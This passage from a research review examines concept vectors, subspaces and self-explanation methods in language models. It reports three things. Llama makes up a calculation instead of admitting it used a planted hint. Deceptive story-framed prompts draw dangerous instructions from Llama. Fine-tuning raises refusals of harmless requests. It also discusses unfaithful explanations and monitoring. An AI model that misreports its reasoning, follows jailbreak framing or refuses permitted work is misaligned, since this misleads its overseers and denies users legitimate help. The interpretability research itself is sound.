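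The drawn vectors also classified descriptions about as accurately as the fitted ones, and sometimes better. However, the comparison was biased in favour of the drawn vectors. Each fitted vector was tested on the 8,000 or so descriptions that its probe had not seen, while the drawn vectors were tested on all 10,000, nearly all of which had contributed to the mean. Averaging many noisy classifiers also tends to improve accuracy. The test shows that the concepts are decodable and that an averaged vector is a good choice, but it doesn't show that a distribution is better than its mean.

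For the hierarchy test, the 16 concepts belonged to four categories: sports events, populated places, animals and film genres. Vectors for concepts in the same category were usually more similar than vectors from different categories, and sports events were especially close together. Some links between categories were also sensible. In the Llama models, "island" was closer to "bird" and "fish" than to "insect" and "cat". These results make the vectors more plausible, though the mean vectors alone would show the same pattern.

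In the intervention test, Zhao and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B for angry film reviews while adding a vector for "joyful" to the last token's hidden state in nearly every layer. GPT-4o then rated how joyful and how disordered the text was. The table compares their vector with a single probe trained on all the data and with the difference between the average joyful and average angry hidden states. The ratings are averaged over nine steering strengths.

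| Vector | Highest joyfulness | Disorder at that strength | Average joyfulness | Average disorder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, within one standard deviation | 2.98 | 4.86 | 1.76 | 4.82 |
| Single probe | 3.02 | 5.92 | 2.01 | 5.22 |
| Difference of averages | 1.80 | 5.44 | 1.33 | 5.07 |

The Gaussian vector and the single probe reach almost the same peak joyfulness. The probe produces more joyful text on average, and the Gaussian vector produces slightly less disordered text. Zhao and colleagues call their vector more robust, but the joyfulness of its text rises and falls more erratically as the strength increases.

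The test also uses a single vector instead of a distribution, because they steer with the average of the drawn vectors. They repeated the test with vectors drawn within two to five standard deviations. An average over many draws should be close to μ in every case, yet at one steering strength the joyfulness scores ranged from 1.68 to 2.98. Much of that difference is probably measurement noise, so the small differences between the best methods mean little.

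### Why a concept might need several directions

A theoretical argument gives a better reason to expect subspaces. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, model text as the product of hidden variables. Each concept z_i has a few possible values, such as past, present and future for tense. Together, the concepts z generate both the text so far, x, and the next token, y:

p(x, y) = Σ_z p(x | z) p(y | z) p(z)

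A language model sees only the text, but to predict the next token well it has to extract information about the concepts. Liu and colleagues prove that, under three conditions, the hidden state f(x) from which an ideally trained model predicts the next token is approximately

f(x) ≈ A [log p(z₁ | x); …; log p(z_ℓ | x)] + b

The bracket contains the logarithm of the probability of each possible value of each concept, given the text. The matrix A has one column for each of these values, and b is a constant vector.

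Suppose the concept "price level" has the values expensive, fair and cheap, with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 for a given review. The logarithms are −0.11, −2.41 and −4.61, so the concept adds −0.11a₁ − 2.41a₂ − 4.61a₃ to the hidden state, where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the concept's columns of A. These columns span a subspace of up to three dimensions, so on this account a concept with several values can need several directions.

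The logarithms come from the softmax function. If g(y) is the model's output vector for token y, then

log [p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x)] = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀))

so the hidden state has a linear relationship with the log-ratios of token probabilities. The proof connects these ratios to the concept probabilities and then solves for f(x).

Solving for f(x) requires the differences between output vectors to span the whole hidden-state space, which is a mild condition for a large vocabulary. The text must also leave almost no uncertainty about its concepts. Long documents may come close to this, but "The bank was" could begin a text about finance or rivers.

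The remaining condition is harder to accept. For any two possible next tokens, the probabilities of the concepts given each token must be nearly the same, and the difference must shrink toward zero as the text determines the concepts more fully. Liu and colleagues argue that this is realistic because a token relates to few concepts and a concept to many tokens. But words that strongly indicate a topic fit the condition badly. If 90% of the occurrences of "goalkeeper" are in sports news, compared with 10% for "the", the difference is at least 0.8.

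Many different mixtures could produce the same hidden states, so researchers can't separate the concepts using the theorem alone. Liu and colleagues train an autoencoder that favours solutions in which few concept values are likely at once. A standard sparse autoencoder pushes most of its features toward zero. Their features are meant to be log-probabilities, for which zero means certainty, so they apply the sparsity penalty to the output of a roughly exponential function.

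They tested this on five small models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained classifiers for 27 concepts, using pairs of texts that differ in one concept, and compared the classifiers' scores with the features that the autoencoders had found without labels. The average correlation was about 0.70 to 0.80 for their best version and 0.60 to 0.70 for sparse autoencoders. On 113 classification datasets with few training examples, their features often did better, but the differences were not statistically significant. On eight datasets where the test texts differed from the training texts, their features did better in nearly every setting.

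These results support decodability, and the higher correlations suggest that the theory leads to a useful method. The results are weaker evidence for the theorem, because the classifiers' scores count as estimates of log-probabilities only if the theorem holds. The theorem also does not guarantee that the variables behind the text match concepts that people would name.

### Training a model to keep its concepts apart

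If a model mixes concepts in its hidden states, one can also fine-tune it to separate them. In *SEER*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a language model so that hidden states for the same concept move closer together and those for different concepts move apart. They call the result self-explaining. The explanation is the region where the hidden state lies, rather than a description in words. For example, a state in the "violence" region indicates that the model is processing something violent.

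Each training step uses two examples of each of B concepts, such as two question-and-answer pairs about violence and two about bias. The method takes the last token's hidden state at a layer about 80% of the way through the model and scales it to length one. If z_k and z′_k are the two vectors for concept k, the separation loss is the average over k of

−log [exp(z_k · z′_k / σ) / Σ_j exp(z_k · z′_j / σ)]

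The fraction compares the similarity within a concept to the similarities between z_k and the second example of every concept. Suppose there are two concepts, violence and bias, and σ = 0.1. If the two violence examples have a similarity of 0.9, and the first has a similarity of 0.7 with the bias example, the fraction is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. Reducing the similarity between violence and bias to 0.2 raises the fraction to 0.999 and lowers the loss to 0.001.

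Training on this loss alone could ruin the model's ability to hold a conversation. The full loss is

separation loss + λ × (change in hidden states on general text + α × change in output on the concept examples)

where the change in output is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Chen and colleagues print this term with a minus sign, which would reward a change in output, but they describe it as a penalty.

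They trained four models with seven to nine billion parameters. On the safety data, the average angle between concepts in Llama-3.1-8B rose from 30 to 74 degrees. Average scores on three general benchmarks changed by less than half a point, although Llama lost about two points on school mathematics. The loss directly rewards larger angles, so the increase shows that training worked.

Risk classification, which assigns a question and answer to one of five risks or to "safe", is a more useful test. One classifier picks the concept whose average hidden state is most similar to the new hidden state, and the other is a linear probe. The 2026 columns come from a later version of the work with a modified training setup.

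| Model | Nearest average, 2025 | Linear probe, 2025 | Nearest average, 2026 | Linear probe, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.6% → 78.7% | 78.3% → 90.8% | 59.2% → 73.0% | 77.8% → 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.7% → 79.3% | 93.1% → 91.9% | 54.2% → 70.8% | 77.4% → 79.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.3% → 79.2% | 72.5% → 90.8% | 59.1% → 79.0% | 75.0% → 80.1% |
| Gemma2-9B | 69.0% → 80.1% | 80.3% → 91.8% | – | – |

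The method mainly makes decodable concepts easier to read. The nearest-average classifier improved greatly in every case. The probe's gains were much smaller in the later version, and in 2025 the probe for Qwen got slightly worse. A probe could already identify 93.1% of the risks in the unmodified Qwen, so the information was there but not arranged in compact, well-separated groups.

The claim also narrows between versions. The first version, from 2025, claims to explain the model's inference faithfully. The second, *Beyond External Monitors* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), appeared in May 2025. Its abstract renames the method TELLME and presents it as a way to make models easier to monitor. Chen and colleagues published a further version at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026.

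The ICML paper argues that later layers continue to use the separated hidden states because training changes the model's own weights. Later layers receive these states, but they may ignore the directions that separate the concepts. Training also penalizes changes in the model's output, which favors giving the same answers after the hidden states have moved. Whether later layers use these directions could be tested by moving a hidden state from one region to another and checking whether the answer changes accordingly.

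### Safer answers and the optimal-transport argument

Chen and colleagues also applied the method to safe and harmful answers. On the BeaverTails test set, the share of safe responses rose from 83.1% to 95.5% for Llama and from 84.3% to 96.2% for Mistral. Qwen and Gemma started higher and also improved. According to the ICML version, they removed the penalty on output changes for this task because they wanted the output to change.

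The loss separates safe answers from harmful ones without marking either group as preferable, so it can't by itself explain why the models became safer. These models had already learned to refuse harmful requests, and clearer separation may trigger refusals more reliably. This would fit the rise in refusals of harmless requests from 6.4% to 18.0% for Llama and from 16.0% to 23.2% for Qwen. But such refusals fell for Mistral and Gemma, so greater caution isn't the whole explanation. The change in behaviour shows that training affected the output, but not that the "harmful" region now controls it.

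To explain the better results, Chen and colleagues use optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. They treat the language model as a classifier that assigns texts to concepts. A theorem that Chuang and colleagues proved in 2021 then limits its error on new texts. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error ≤ share of training texts with margin at most τ + (L/τ) × spread + √(log(1/δ) / 2n)

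The margin is the correct concept's score minus the highest score of any other concept. L measures how quickly the margin can change as the hidden state moves, and n is the number of training texts. To calculate the spread, one draws two sets of texts from the same concept, pairs texts across the sets to minimize the total distance between their hidden states, and averages this distance over many draws. L and the spread are averages over the concepts.

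Pulling a concept's hidden states together reduces the spread, and pushing concepts apart should leave fewer texts with small margins. Both changes lower the limit on the error, provided L doesn't rise enough to offset them, but lowering the limit doesn't guarantee a lower error. When Chen and colleagues trained probes on just two classes, safe and harmful, accuracy improved for three models but fell from 91.2% to 82.1% for Qwen. The theorem is about classifying concepts, so it doesn't show that the model relies on them when it generates text.

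### Patching a subspace during in-context learning

*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests reliance most directly. In-context learning is a model's ability to infer a task from examples in the prompt, without changing its weights. For example, given several pairs of countries and capitals followed by another country, the model continues with that country's capital. The concept here is the relation between the two words in each pair.

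Tang and colleagues start from linear regression. A task has a weight vector w, and the correct answer for an input x is w · x. If all the tasks in a family differ only along r directions, the columns of a matrix U, then w = Uβ and

w · x = β · (Uᵀx)

The learner needs to estimate only the r numbers in β, even if x has thousands of entries. For ridge regression, a standard method that penalises large weights, the paper proves that the prediction splits exactly into an estimate based on these r coordinates and an error term from the other directions. The paper says this result doesn't prove how a transformer works, but suggests looking for a small subspace that holds the information needed for the task.

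They took 34 relations from CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements, and gave Llama-3-8B prompts with 12 examples. The examples in a clean prompt all follow one relation, while those in a corrupted prompt have shuffled or otherwise inconsistent answers. Copying the whole hidden state at the last token from the clean run into the corrupted run had almost no effect up to layer 14 and a strong effect after layer 21. They chose layer 30 of the model's 32 layers.

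To estimate the subspace, they calculated how the entries of the hidden state vary together with the entries of the correct answer's output vector. They kept the fewest directions that account for 98% of this shared variation, which was 68 to 73 of the 4,096 dimensions. If P projects onto this subspace, the patched hidden state is

h_patched = h_corrupted + P(h_clean − h_corrupted)

Replacing P with I − P, where I is the identity matrix, patches everything outside the subspace instead. The table includes a repeat with Qwen2.5-7B and a translation task in which English–French examples compete with English–Spanish ones. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

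| Test | Subspace | No patch | Clean prompt | Whole state patched | Subspace patched | Rest patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, factual relations | 73 of 4,096 | 40.0 | 66.0 | 65.5 | 60.5 | 40.0 |
| Qwen, factual relations | 45 of 3,584 | 32.5 | 57.0 | 57.0 | 53.0 | 21.0 |
| Llama, translation | 92 of 4,096 | about 0 | 73.0 | 52.6 | 29.6 | 0.7 |

For the factual relations, the subspace recovers 78.8% of the accuracy gap in Llama and 83.7% in Qwen, while the rest recovers none of it. For translation, the subspace recovers only 40.5%. Another experiment on Llama copied hidden states from one relation into a prompt for another. The answer switched to the new relation in 58.8% of cases with the learned subspace, compared with 2.3% for a random subspace of the same size and 3.3% for one estimated from unrelated relations. The number of patched dimensions therefore can't explain the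 effect.

The subspace is also fairly stable. The number of directions stayed between 61 and 74 as Tang and colleagues varied the number of texts and examples. The directions themselves may have differed, but hidden states for the same task were more similar across three prompt formats inside the subspace (cosine similarity of 0.98) than outside it (0.79).

The rest of the hidden state also carries some information about the task. When the researchers added the effect of the examples to a run without examples, the part outside the subspace gave 39% accuracy with one example and 58% with 12. The part inside rose from 51% to about 66%, and the full model reached 75%. They conclude that the subspace carries most, but not all, of the recoverable information about the task.

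This is good evidence that the model's output depends on the subspace, but it doesn't establish that the subspace represents the relation. Tang and colleagues fitted the subspace to the output vectors of the correct answers, two layers before the end of the model, so it may mostly contain directions for answers such as "Paris" rather than for the relation between a country and its capital. The number of directions also suggests this. If each relation had one fixed position, 34 relations would differ along at most 33 directions, and French and Spanish along only one, but the method found about 70 directions for the relations and 92 for the two languages. In the middle layers, swapping the whole hidden state began to change the relation before swapping the subspace did, so the model seems to represent the task earlier in some other form.

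Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention* that, despite the success of interventions on hidden states, nobody had examined whether they can locate the faithful concepts. For in-context learning, a swap between countries would help test this, such as copying the subspace component from a prompt that asks for the capital of France into one that asks for the language of Japan. The model should answer "Tokyo" if the component carries the relation and "Paris" if it carries the answer. The published swaps use entities that take part in both relations, so they can't distinguish between these possibilities.

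## Models that describe their own concept vectors in words

A concept vector is a list of numbers, so someone still has to work out what it stands for. Other language models named the concepts in the gated concept adapters, but a model can also describe its own vectors. Researchers insert a vector into the model as if it were a word, then ask the model what the word means.

A model's description of its own concept vector can be correct without explaining any of the model's decisions. Suppose a model correctly describes one of its vectors as "complaints about high prices", and the vector is active while the model processes a restaurant review that complains about high prices and a rude waiter. The model may still have predicted a low rating because of the waiter.

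### Inserting a vector in place of a word

Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, used a language model's ability to summarise a message in its prompt to read its hidden states. They run the model on a text and copy one hidden state. Then they run the same model on a second prompt, which asks for a summary of a message but has placeholder tokens where the message would be. At an early layer, they overwrite the placeholders' hidden states with the copied vector, and the model writes its summary.

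Unlike a probe, the method needs no training and isn't limited to a concept chosen in advance. A vector from a late layer can make sense at an early one because each layer adds its output to the hidden state instead of replacing it. Chen and colleagues suggest that this gives the layers a shared format.

In tests on descriptions of simulated game worlds, SelfIE chose correctly between two possible states of an object 60% to 80% of the time, depending on the layer, about as often as a linear probe trained on 100 examples. This shows that the method can recover some of the information in a hidden state.

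The model also tends to keep writing after it has used up that information. If a vector represents Mount Everest, the model may write "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", although only the name came from the vector. To detect this, Chen and colleagues calculate a relevancy score for each token t:

relevancy = p(t | prompt, words so far, vector) − p(t | prompt, words so far)

"Everest" should score high because the model would be unlikely to write it without the vector, while "tourist" should score low because the words before it already make it likely.

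A more serious problem is that the description depends on the length of the inserted vector. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, give the example of a sparse autoencoder feature for code that tells a program how to respond to events. At one length, the model described it as "a small hill or mound of earth". At twice that length, it wrote about a device that detects events, and at three times the original length, it wrote about a formal meeting. The best length differs between vectors, and the text is just as fluent when the length is wrong, so a reader can't tell which description to believe.

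### An adapter with 4,097 parameters

Pepper and colleagues leave the language model unchanged and train a small adapter that transforms each vector before it is inserted into the model. They use two kinds of training pairs: sparse autoencoder features with labels that a language model wrote earlier, and vectors for 49,637 Wikipedia topics with the topics as labels. To get a topic vector, they take the hidden state for a prompt such as "Tell me about bananas" and subtract the average over all topics. Training adjusts the adapter so that the model assigns a higher probability to the known label.

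The smallest adapter that works well is an affine map:

f(h) = αh + b

The adapter multiplies the vector by a number α and adds a bias vector b, which is the same for every input. If the hidden state has d_model entries, the adapter has d_model + 1 parameters, or 4,097 for a hidden size of 4,096. Replacing α with a full matrix W would raise that to 4,096² + 4,096, or about 16.8 million.

The table shows the loss on sparse autoencoder features that the adapters had not seen in training. A lower loss means the model assigns the known labels a higher probability.

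| Adapter | Parameters | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.834 |
| αh | 1 | 4.543 |
| αh + b | 4,097 | 1.787 |
| αh + UVᵀh + b, where U and V have 64 columns | 528,000 | 1.619 |
| Wh + b | 16.8 million | 1.743 |

The bias accounts for about 85% of the best adapter's improvement. With it, the typical probability of a label's next token rises from about 1% to 17%. But the bias is the same for every vector, so it can't contain information about any particular one, and much of what it adds is the general form of a label.

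Pepper and colleagues demonstrate this by inserting a vector of zeros, which leaves only the bias. An adapter trained on feature labels then produces "The assistant is providing a list of options or alternatives." One trained on Wikipedia topics outputs "the Russian composer who wrote the opera Eugene Onegin". In another experiment, they trained an adapter on labels written in capitals. Short vectors produced descriptions in capitals, long vectors almost never did, and accuracy was highest at intermediate lengths. When the vector is too weak, the description has the right form and may be quite specific, but is unrelated to the vector.

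The full matrix memorised the feature labels, with a loss of only 0.64 on its training data. But it did best on the topic vectors, which vary mainly along about 200 directions and so leave less room for memorising. In a search among all the topics, its descriptions matched the correct topic best 93.7% of the time, compared with 79.4% for the 4,097-parameter adapter and 1.3% for the model without an adapter.

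### Descriptions that beat the training labels

A sparse autoencoder feature allows a direct test of a description. In generation scoring, the model writes short conversations that fit the description, and the researchers check whether the feature activates on them. In detection scoring, a judge model uses the description to pick out existing passages that activate the feature. Pepper and colleagues report these results for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct:

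| Source of the description | Generated texts that activate the feature | Detection F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter αh + b | 66.8% | 0.760 |
| Adapter αh + UVᵀh + b | 69.7% | 0.747 |
| Training labels and five paraphrases of each | 60.4% | 0.701 |
| Training labels | 50.0% | 0.673 |
| No adapter | 48.1% | 0.538 |

The adapters thus describe features better than the labels they learned from. An adapter trained on thousands of labels can average out their many errors, much as a line fitted through noisy measurements can be more accurate than any one measurement. For example, the training label for the event-handling feature was "The assistant should complete a code snippet", which 51 features shared. Only 2% of the texts written from that label activated the feature, compared with 100% for the adapter's description, "Event listener and callback function definitions in code".

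The lead of about 20 points over the training labels exaggerates the gain. Each method supplies six candidates, and the one that scores best in a first round is scored again in a second. Six copies of one label leave nothing to choose between, so the paraphrases are a fairer comparison. The adapter leads them by 9 points. It still has an advantage in that comparison, because inserting the vector at six different lengths can produce six different ideas. This helps when a test can choose among them, but no such test is available for an arbitrary hidden state.

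An earlier version of the work, *Self-Interpretable Concept Representations*, reported scores of 71% and 63%. The second round of scoring may explain much of the change, because keeping the best of six noisy scores inflates the result even when the labels are identical. The advantage is also less consistent in smaller models. An adapter for Llama-3.1-8B only tied with the training labels on detection, and one for Gemma-2-9B scored 38.9% on generation, compared with 39.1% for the paraphrases.

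Pepper and colleagues also applied an adapter to ordinary hidden states. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct completes "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of" with "Athens", neither the prompt nor the answer mentions Plato. They generated descriptions of hidden states for 500 such questions. The missing name appeared in at least one description for 91.0% of the questions with the adapter and 56.4% without it. Linear probes recovered the name for 85.6%.

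These figures depend on generating 6,400 descriptions per question, with ten samples for each of 20 token positions in each of 32 layers. Among the questions where both versions succeeded, only about 4% of the adapter's descriptions contained the name, so someone who didn't already know the answer would have to pick "Plato" out of all the others. The name may also come from the second run of the model, which can recall the author while writing the description even if the hidden state represents only *The Republic*.

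*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) raises a similar concern about models trained to describe another model's hidden states. On some tasks, the describing model did no better with those hidden states than with the original text alone. A fair test therefore needs questions that can't be answered from the text alone.

### Whether a model explains itself best

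Researchers can also train the language model itself to give explanations. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) run standard interpretability experiments on a target model, then fine-tune an explainer to predict the results in words. The explainer can be a copy of the target or a different model. Their privileged access hypothesis is that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than other models trained to explain them.

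Their explainers learn three tasks:

- Feature description: the explainer receives a vector in place of a token and describes the inputs that activate it.
- Activation patching: the explainer predicts how the output changes when a hidden state from another text replaces the original. For example, a hidden state from "Rome is the capital of" may change the answer to "Paris is the capital of" from "France" to "Italy".
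- Input ablation: the explainer predicts how the answer to a multiple-choice question changes when someone removes a hint such as "Hint: B".

The target model for feature description is Llama-3.1-8B. The first column of scores shows how well the descriptions agree with existing feature labels. The second column scores descriptions of whole hidden states by how well another model can use the description to predict where the vector will be active.

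| Explainer | Sparse autoencoder features | Whole hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B with a pretrained projection | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

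Fine-tuning clearly improves the explanations, and the target model explains its own features better than a much larger model does. The target model also learns from little data. With 1,024 features per layer (0.8% of the training set), Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, compared with 24% to 66% for Qwen.

But Llama-3-8B, an earlier version, does about as well as the target. This suggests that an explainer mainly needs hidden states in a similar format, whether or not they are its own. The hidden states of Qwen and the 70B model differ in size from the target's, so these models need a projection, a matrix that translates the target's vectors. Training this matrix in advance nearly triples the 70B model's score on whole hidden states. Li and colleagues also find that explainers do better when their hidden states resemble the target's.

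For the other two tasks, the target model is Qwen3-8B. Qwen predicted patching results exactly in 64.0% of cases, and Llama did so in 54.1%. On the hint task, Qwen scored 83.4% and Llama 58.1%. Before training, Qwen scored only 8.9% on the hint task and rarely predicted that a hint mattered.

The hint task doesn't depend on a projection, since the explainer reads only text, so it gives better evidence that being a copy of the target helps. The result doesn't show that the explainer inspects the target's computation, because a copy of Qwen can answer the question itself to work out what Qwen would say without the hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used the same pair of models on a broader range of input changes and found no advantage for self-explanation in either direction. It suggests that the effect may be fragile, or that broader tasks need more training data before it appears.

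The explainer in these experiments is also a fine-tuned copy, while the target stays fixed, so Li and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense. With Pepper and colleagues' adapter, the model describing the vectors is identical to the one under study, but the adapter learns only to label vectors, not to predict the results of interventions. In a later variation, Anthropic trains a single adapter across many fine-tuned models with known behaviours, so that the adapter makes a model report what it has learned.

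### Questions answered through a concept bottleneck

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) fine-tune a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's hidden states. The answers are easy to read, but readers can't tell which parts of the hidden states they came from. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) put a concept bottleneck between the two models to make the answers traceable.

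Their encoder reads the hidden state a of each token at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It has a dictionary of 32,768 concepts, keeps the 16 most active and turns them back into a vector:

a′ = W_emb TopK(W_enc a + b_enc)

TopK sets all but the 16 largest scores to zero. The decoder, a copy of Llama with a small trainable adapter, receives the resulting vectors and a question, but never the original hidden states. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so its concepts have to be useful for many different questions.

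Training has two stages. In the first, Huang and colleagues divide web passages into three parts of 16 tokens each. Llama processes the first two, the encoder compresses the hidden states of the second, and the decoder predicts the third. An extra loss revives concepts that have stopped activating. In a run without this loss, nearly a third of the concepts went unused. The second stage freezes the encoder and trains the decoder to answer questions about Llama's assumptions about a user, such as their job or marital status. A separate procedure then generates a description of each concept from the texts that activate it most.

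The decoder can reveal things that Llama doesn't report when asked. In one test, Llama received a "top-secret shortcut" containing the answer to a question about large prime numbers. When asked afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to make up a clever calculation, but the decoder often mentioned the hint. In another test, deceptive prompts got Llama to give dangerous instructions as part of a story about a dream. The decoder identified the harmful action in 50% of cases, compared with less than 30% for LatentQA and for asking Llama directly.

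The bottleneck sometimes makes the decoder much less accurate. On another type of trick prompt, the decoder did more than three times as well when Huang and colleagues removed the bottleneck and gave it the full hidden states. The version without a bottleneck was also best at revealing the secret hint, but a reader can't trace its answers to a few concepts.

Even a traceable answer may give the wrong reason for a decision. When Llama refuses harmful requests, it usually cites the user's safety, but the decoder's answers mentioned legal liability about half the time. Huang and colleagues checked the concepts and found one related to legal matters among the most active in 48 of 50 prompts. They regard this as independent support because the concept's description came from a separate procedure. But the decoder's answer depends on those same concepts, so some agreement is expected. The description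 also begins with "tokens like '.'", and their example prompt, "Give me instructions to build a bomb.", ends in a full stop. Testing harmless requests that end in a full stop would help show whether the punctuation activates the concept.

Their second example is more convincing. Llama often judges 9.11 to be greater than 9.9, and concepts related to dates were active in over 90% of such comparisons. Meng and colleagues had already shown that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the error, which connects the concept to the mistake. There is no corresponding experiment for the refusals.

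### From describing a vector to explaining a decision

Newer methods try to make descriptions more complete. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes Natural Language Autoencoders, in which one model turns a hidden state into text and another turns the text back into a hidden state. The models are trained to make the reconstruction accurate, and it captures 60% to 80% of the variation in the hidden states of the largest models. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) reconstruct the source text from a hidden state and have a separate, frozen model answer questions about it, so a reader can inspect the reconstructed text. Both methods describe what the hidden state contains. A perfect description of the restaurant review's hidden state would mention both the prices and the waiter, but not which of them lowered the rating.

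*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) defines a stricter standard for a model's explanations of its own answers. Suppose a hint in the prompt changes the model's answer. The explanation has causal access to the hint only if the hint itself influences the computation that produces the explanation. An explanation that merely justifies the changed answer doesn't meet this standard. Finding the hint in the hidden states with a probe isn't enough either, because the hint's words are still in the prompt.

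Researchers can't observe a model's reasons directly, so they test explanations with proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these proxies make different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. Many proxies change the input and check whether the explanation changes with it. In *NeuroFaith*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026) instead look for the explanation's concepts inside the model.

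### NeuroFaith

NeuroFaith works in three steps. The model answers a question and then explains its answer in ordinary language. A second language model extracts the concepts c₁ to c_p that the explanation treats as important. An interpretability method then gives each concept a score I(c_i), and the explanation's faithfulness is the share of concepts with a positive score:

F = (1/p) Σ_i 1[I(c_i) > 0]

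The bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If three of an explanation's four concepts pass, its faithfulness is 75%. The measure doesn't penalise omissions, so an explanation that names one minor influence and leaves out the decisive one can still score 100%.

The first task is two-step reasoning. To name the home country of the director of *Persona*, a model can first identify Ingmar Bergman and then recall that he was Swedish. If the explanation mentions Bergman, NeuroFaith checks whether his name appears in descriptions of the relevant hidden states, produced with Patchscopes, a method closely related to SelfIE. The second task is classification, using AG News and LEDGAR, a set of legal documents. Here, Bhan and colleagues gradually subtract a concept vector from the hidden states and measure how the probability of the predicted class changes.

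The table gives the average faithfulness of explanations for correct and incorrect answers.

| Model | Two-step reasoning, correct / incorrect | AG News, correct / incorrect | LEDGAR, correct / incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 48.4% / 57.6% | 54.6% / 65.1% | 58.9% / 40.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.8% / 55.0% | 96.0% / 92.3% | 56.0% / 58.3% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 68.8% / 60.2% | 74.0% / 72.4% | 53.0% / 31.6% |
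| Mistral-7B | 51.1% / 32.6% | 86.6% / 84.1% | 94.8% / 84.4% |

Explanations of correct answers were more faithful than explanations of incorrect answers in nine of the 12 comparisons. Larger Gemma models gave more faithful explanations on two-step reasoning but not consistently on classification. Even when the final answer was correct, NeuroFaith found the correct intermediate name in the hidden states only 48% to 65% of the time. Bhan and colleagues suggest that the models sometimes take shortcuts, such as associating *Persona* directly with Sweden.

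Alternatively, the descriptions may have missed the name. In Pepper and colleagues' experiment with similar questions, descriptions made without an adapter missed the name for 44% of the questions, and the adapter recovered it in most of those cases. Some explanations that NeuroFaith classifies as unfaithful may therefore be accurate. It may also classify unfaithful explanations as faithful, since a model may represent "Bergman" without using the name to reach "Sweden".

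The classification test is stronger, since it intervenes on the concept. But Bhan and colleagues define the score as the change in the prediction's probability as they remove more of the concept, and count positive scores. Read literally, this definition favors concepts whose removal makes the prediction more likely, so they presumably reverse the sign in practice. The test also depends on the concept vector. If the vector for "business" also carries information about politics, removing it can change the prediction for a reason missing from the explanation.

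Bhan and colleagues then trained linear probes on hidden states from the end of each explanation to tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. The probes had F1 scores of 61.1% to 74.5%. These scores are modest, because if half the explanations are faithful, a probe that labels all of them faithful has an F1 of 67% for that class.

They also steered the models with the probes' directions on two-step reasoning. Adding the faithfulness vector to the hidden states made 8.7% to 11.1% of the unfaithful explanations faithful, depending on the Gemma model. Subtracting a hallucination vector did almost as well, at 8.5% to 10.0%, and subtracting a deceptiveness vector changed about 4%. Any disturbance of the hidden states might also make some explanations faithful, because the model would name a different person. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show how often this happens.

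## Concept bottlenecks for text generation

A text generator has to choose each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, while a classifier chooses from a handful of labels. A few named concepts can't determine the next token. Suppose a model has only four concept scores, for world, sports, business and technology news. A match report has about the same scores after "the goalkeeper" as after "the goalkeeper saved the", but the first needs a verb next and the second needs a noun. If the scores keep their stated meaning, a model that uses only them has to give about the same token probabilities in both places. Even with 768 concept scores, Ranjbar and colleagues' Qwen model filled in missing verbs less accurately than the same model without concepts.

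Generators therefore usually have a side channel of unnamed units. Gao and colleagues trace the design to Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) and Havasi and colleagues (2022). They still count such models as interpretable by design, but say that the explanations match the computation less closely in exchange for more capability. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) formally requires the output to stay the same when a change to the input leaves every shared concept the same, and side channels are built to violate this requirement.

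### Side channels in image generators

Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, built side channels into three families of image generators. Their concept layer computes two vectors for each of k concepts, w_i⁺ for when the concept is present and w_i⁻ for when it is absent. A small network predicts the probability ĉ_i that the concept is present, and the layer mixes the two vectors accordingly:

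w_i = ĉ_i w_i⁺ + (1 − ĉ_i) w_i⁻

Another network produces one more vector, w_(k+1), for everything the named concepts don't cover. The rest of the generator receives all k + 1 vectors. A user can add a smile to a face by setting ĉ_i for "smiling" to 1.

If the unnamed vector contained a copy of "smiling", changing the named one might have little effect. Ismail and colleagues therefore add an orthogonality loss to the usual generation loss and concept loss. For each image, it averages the size of the cosine similarity between the unnamed vector and each named one:

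orthogonality loss = (1/k) Σ_i |cos(w_i, w_(k+1))|

The loss is zero when the unnamed vector is perpendicular to all the others.

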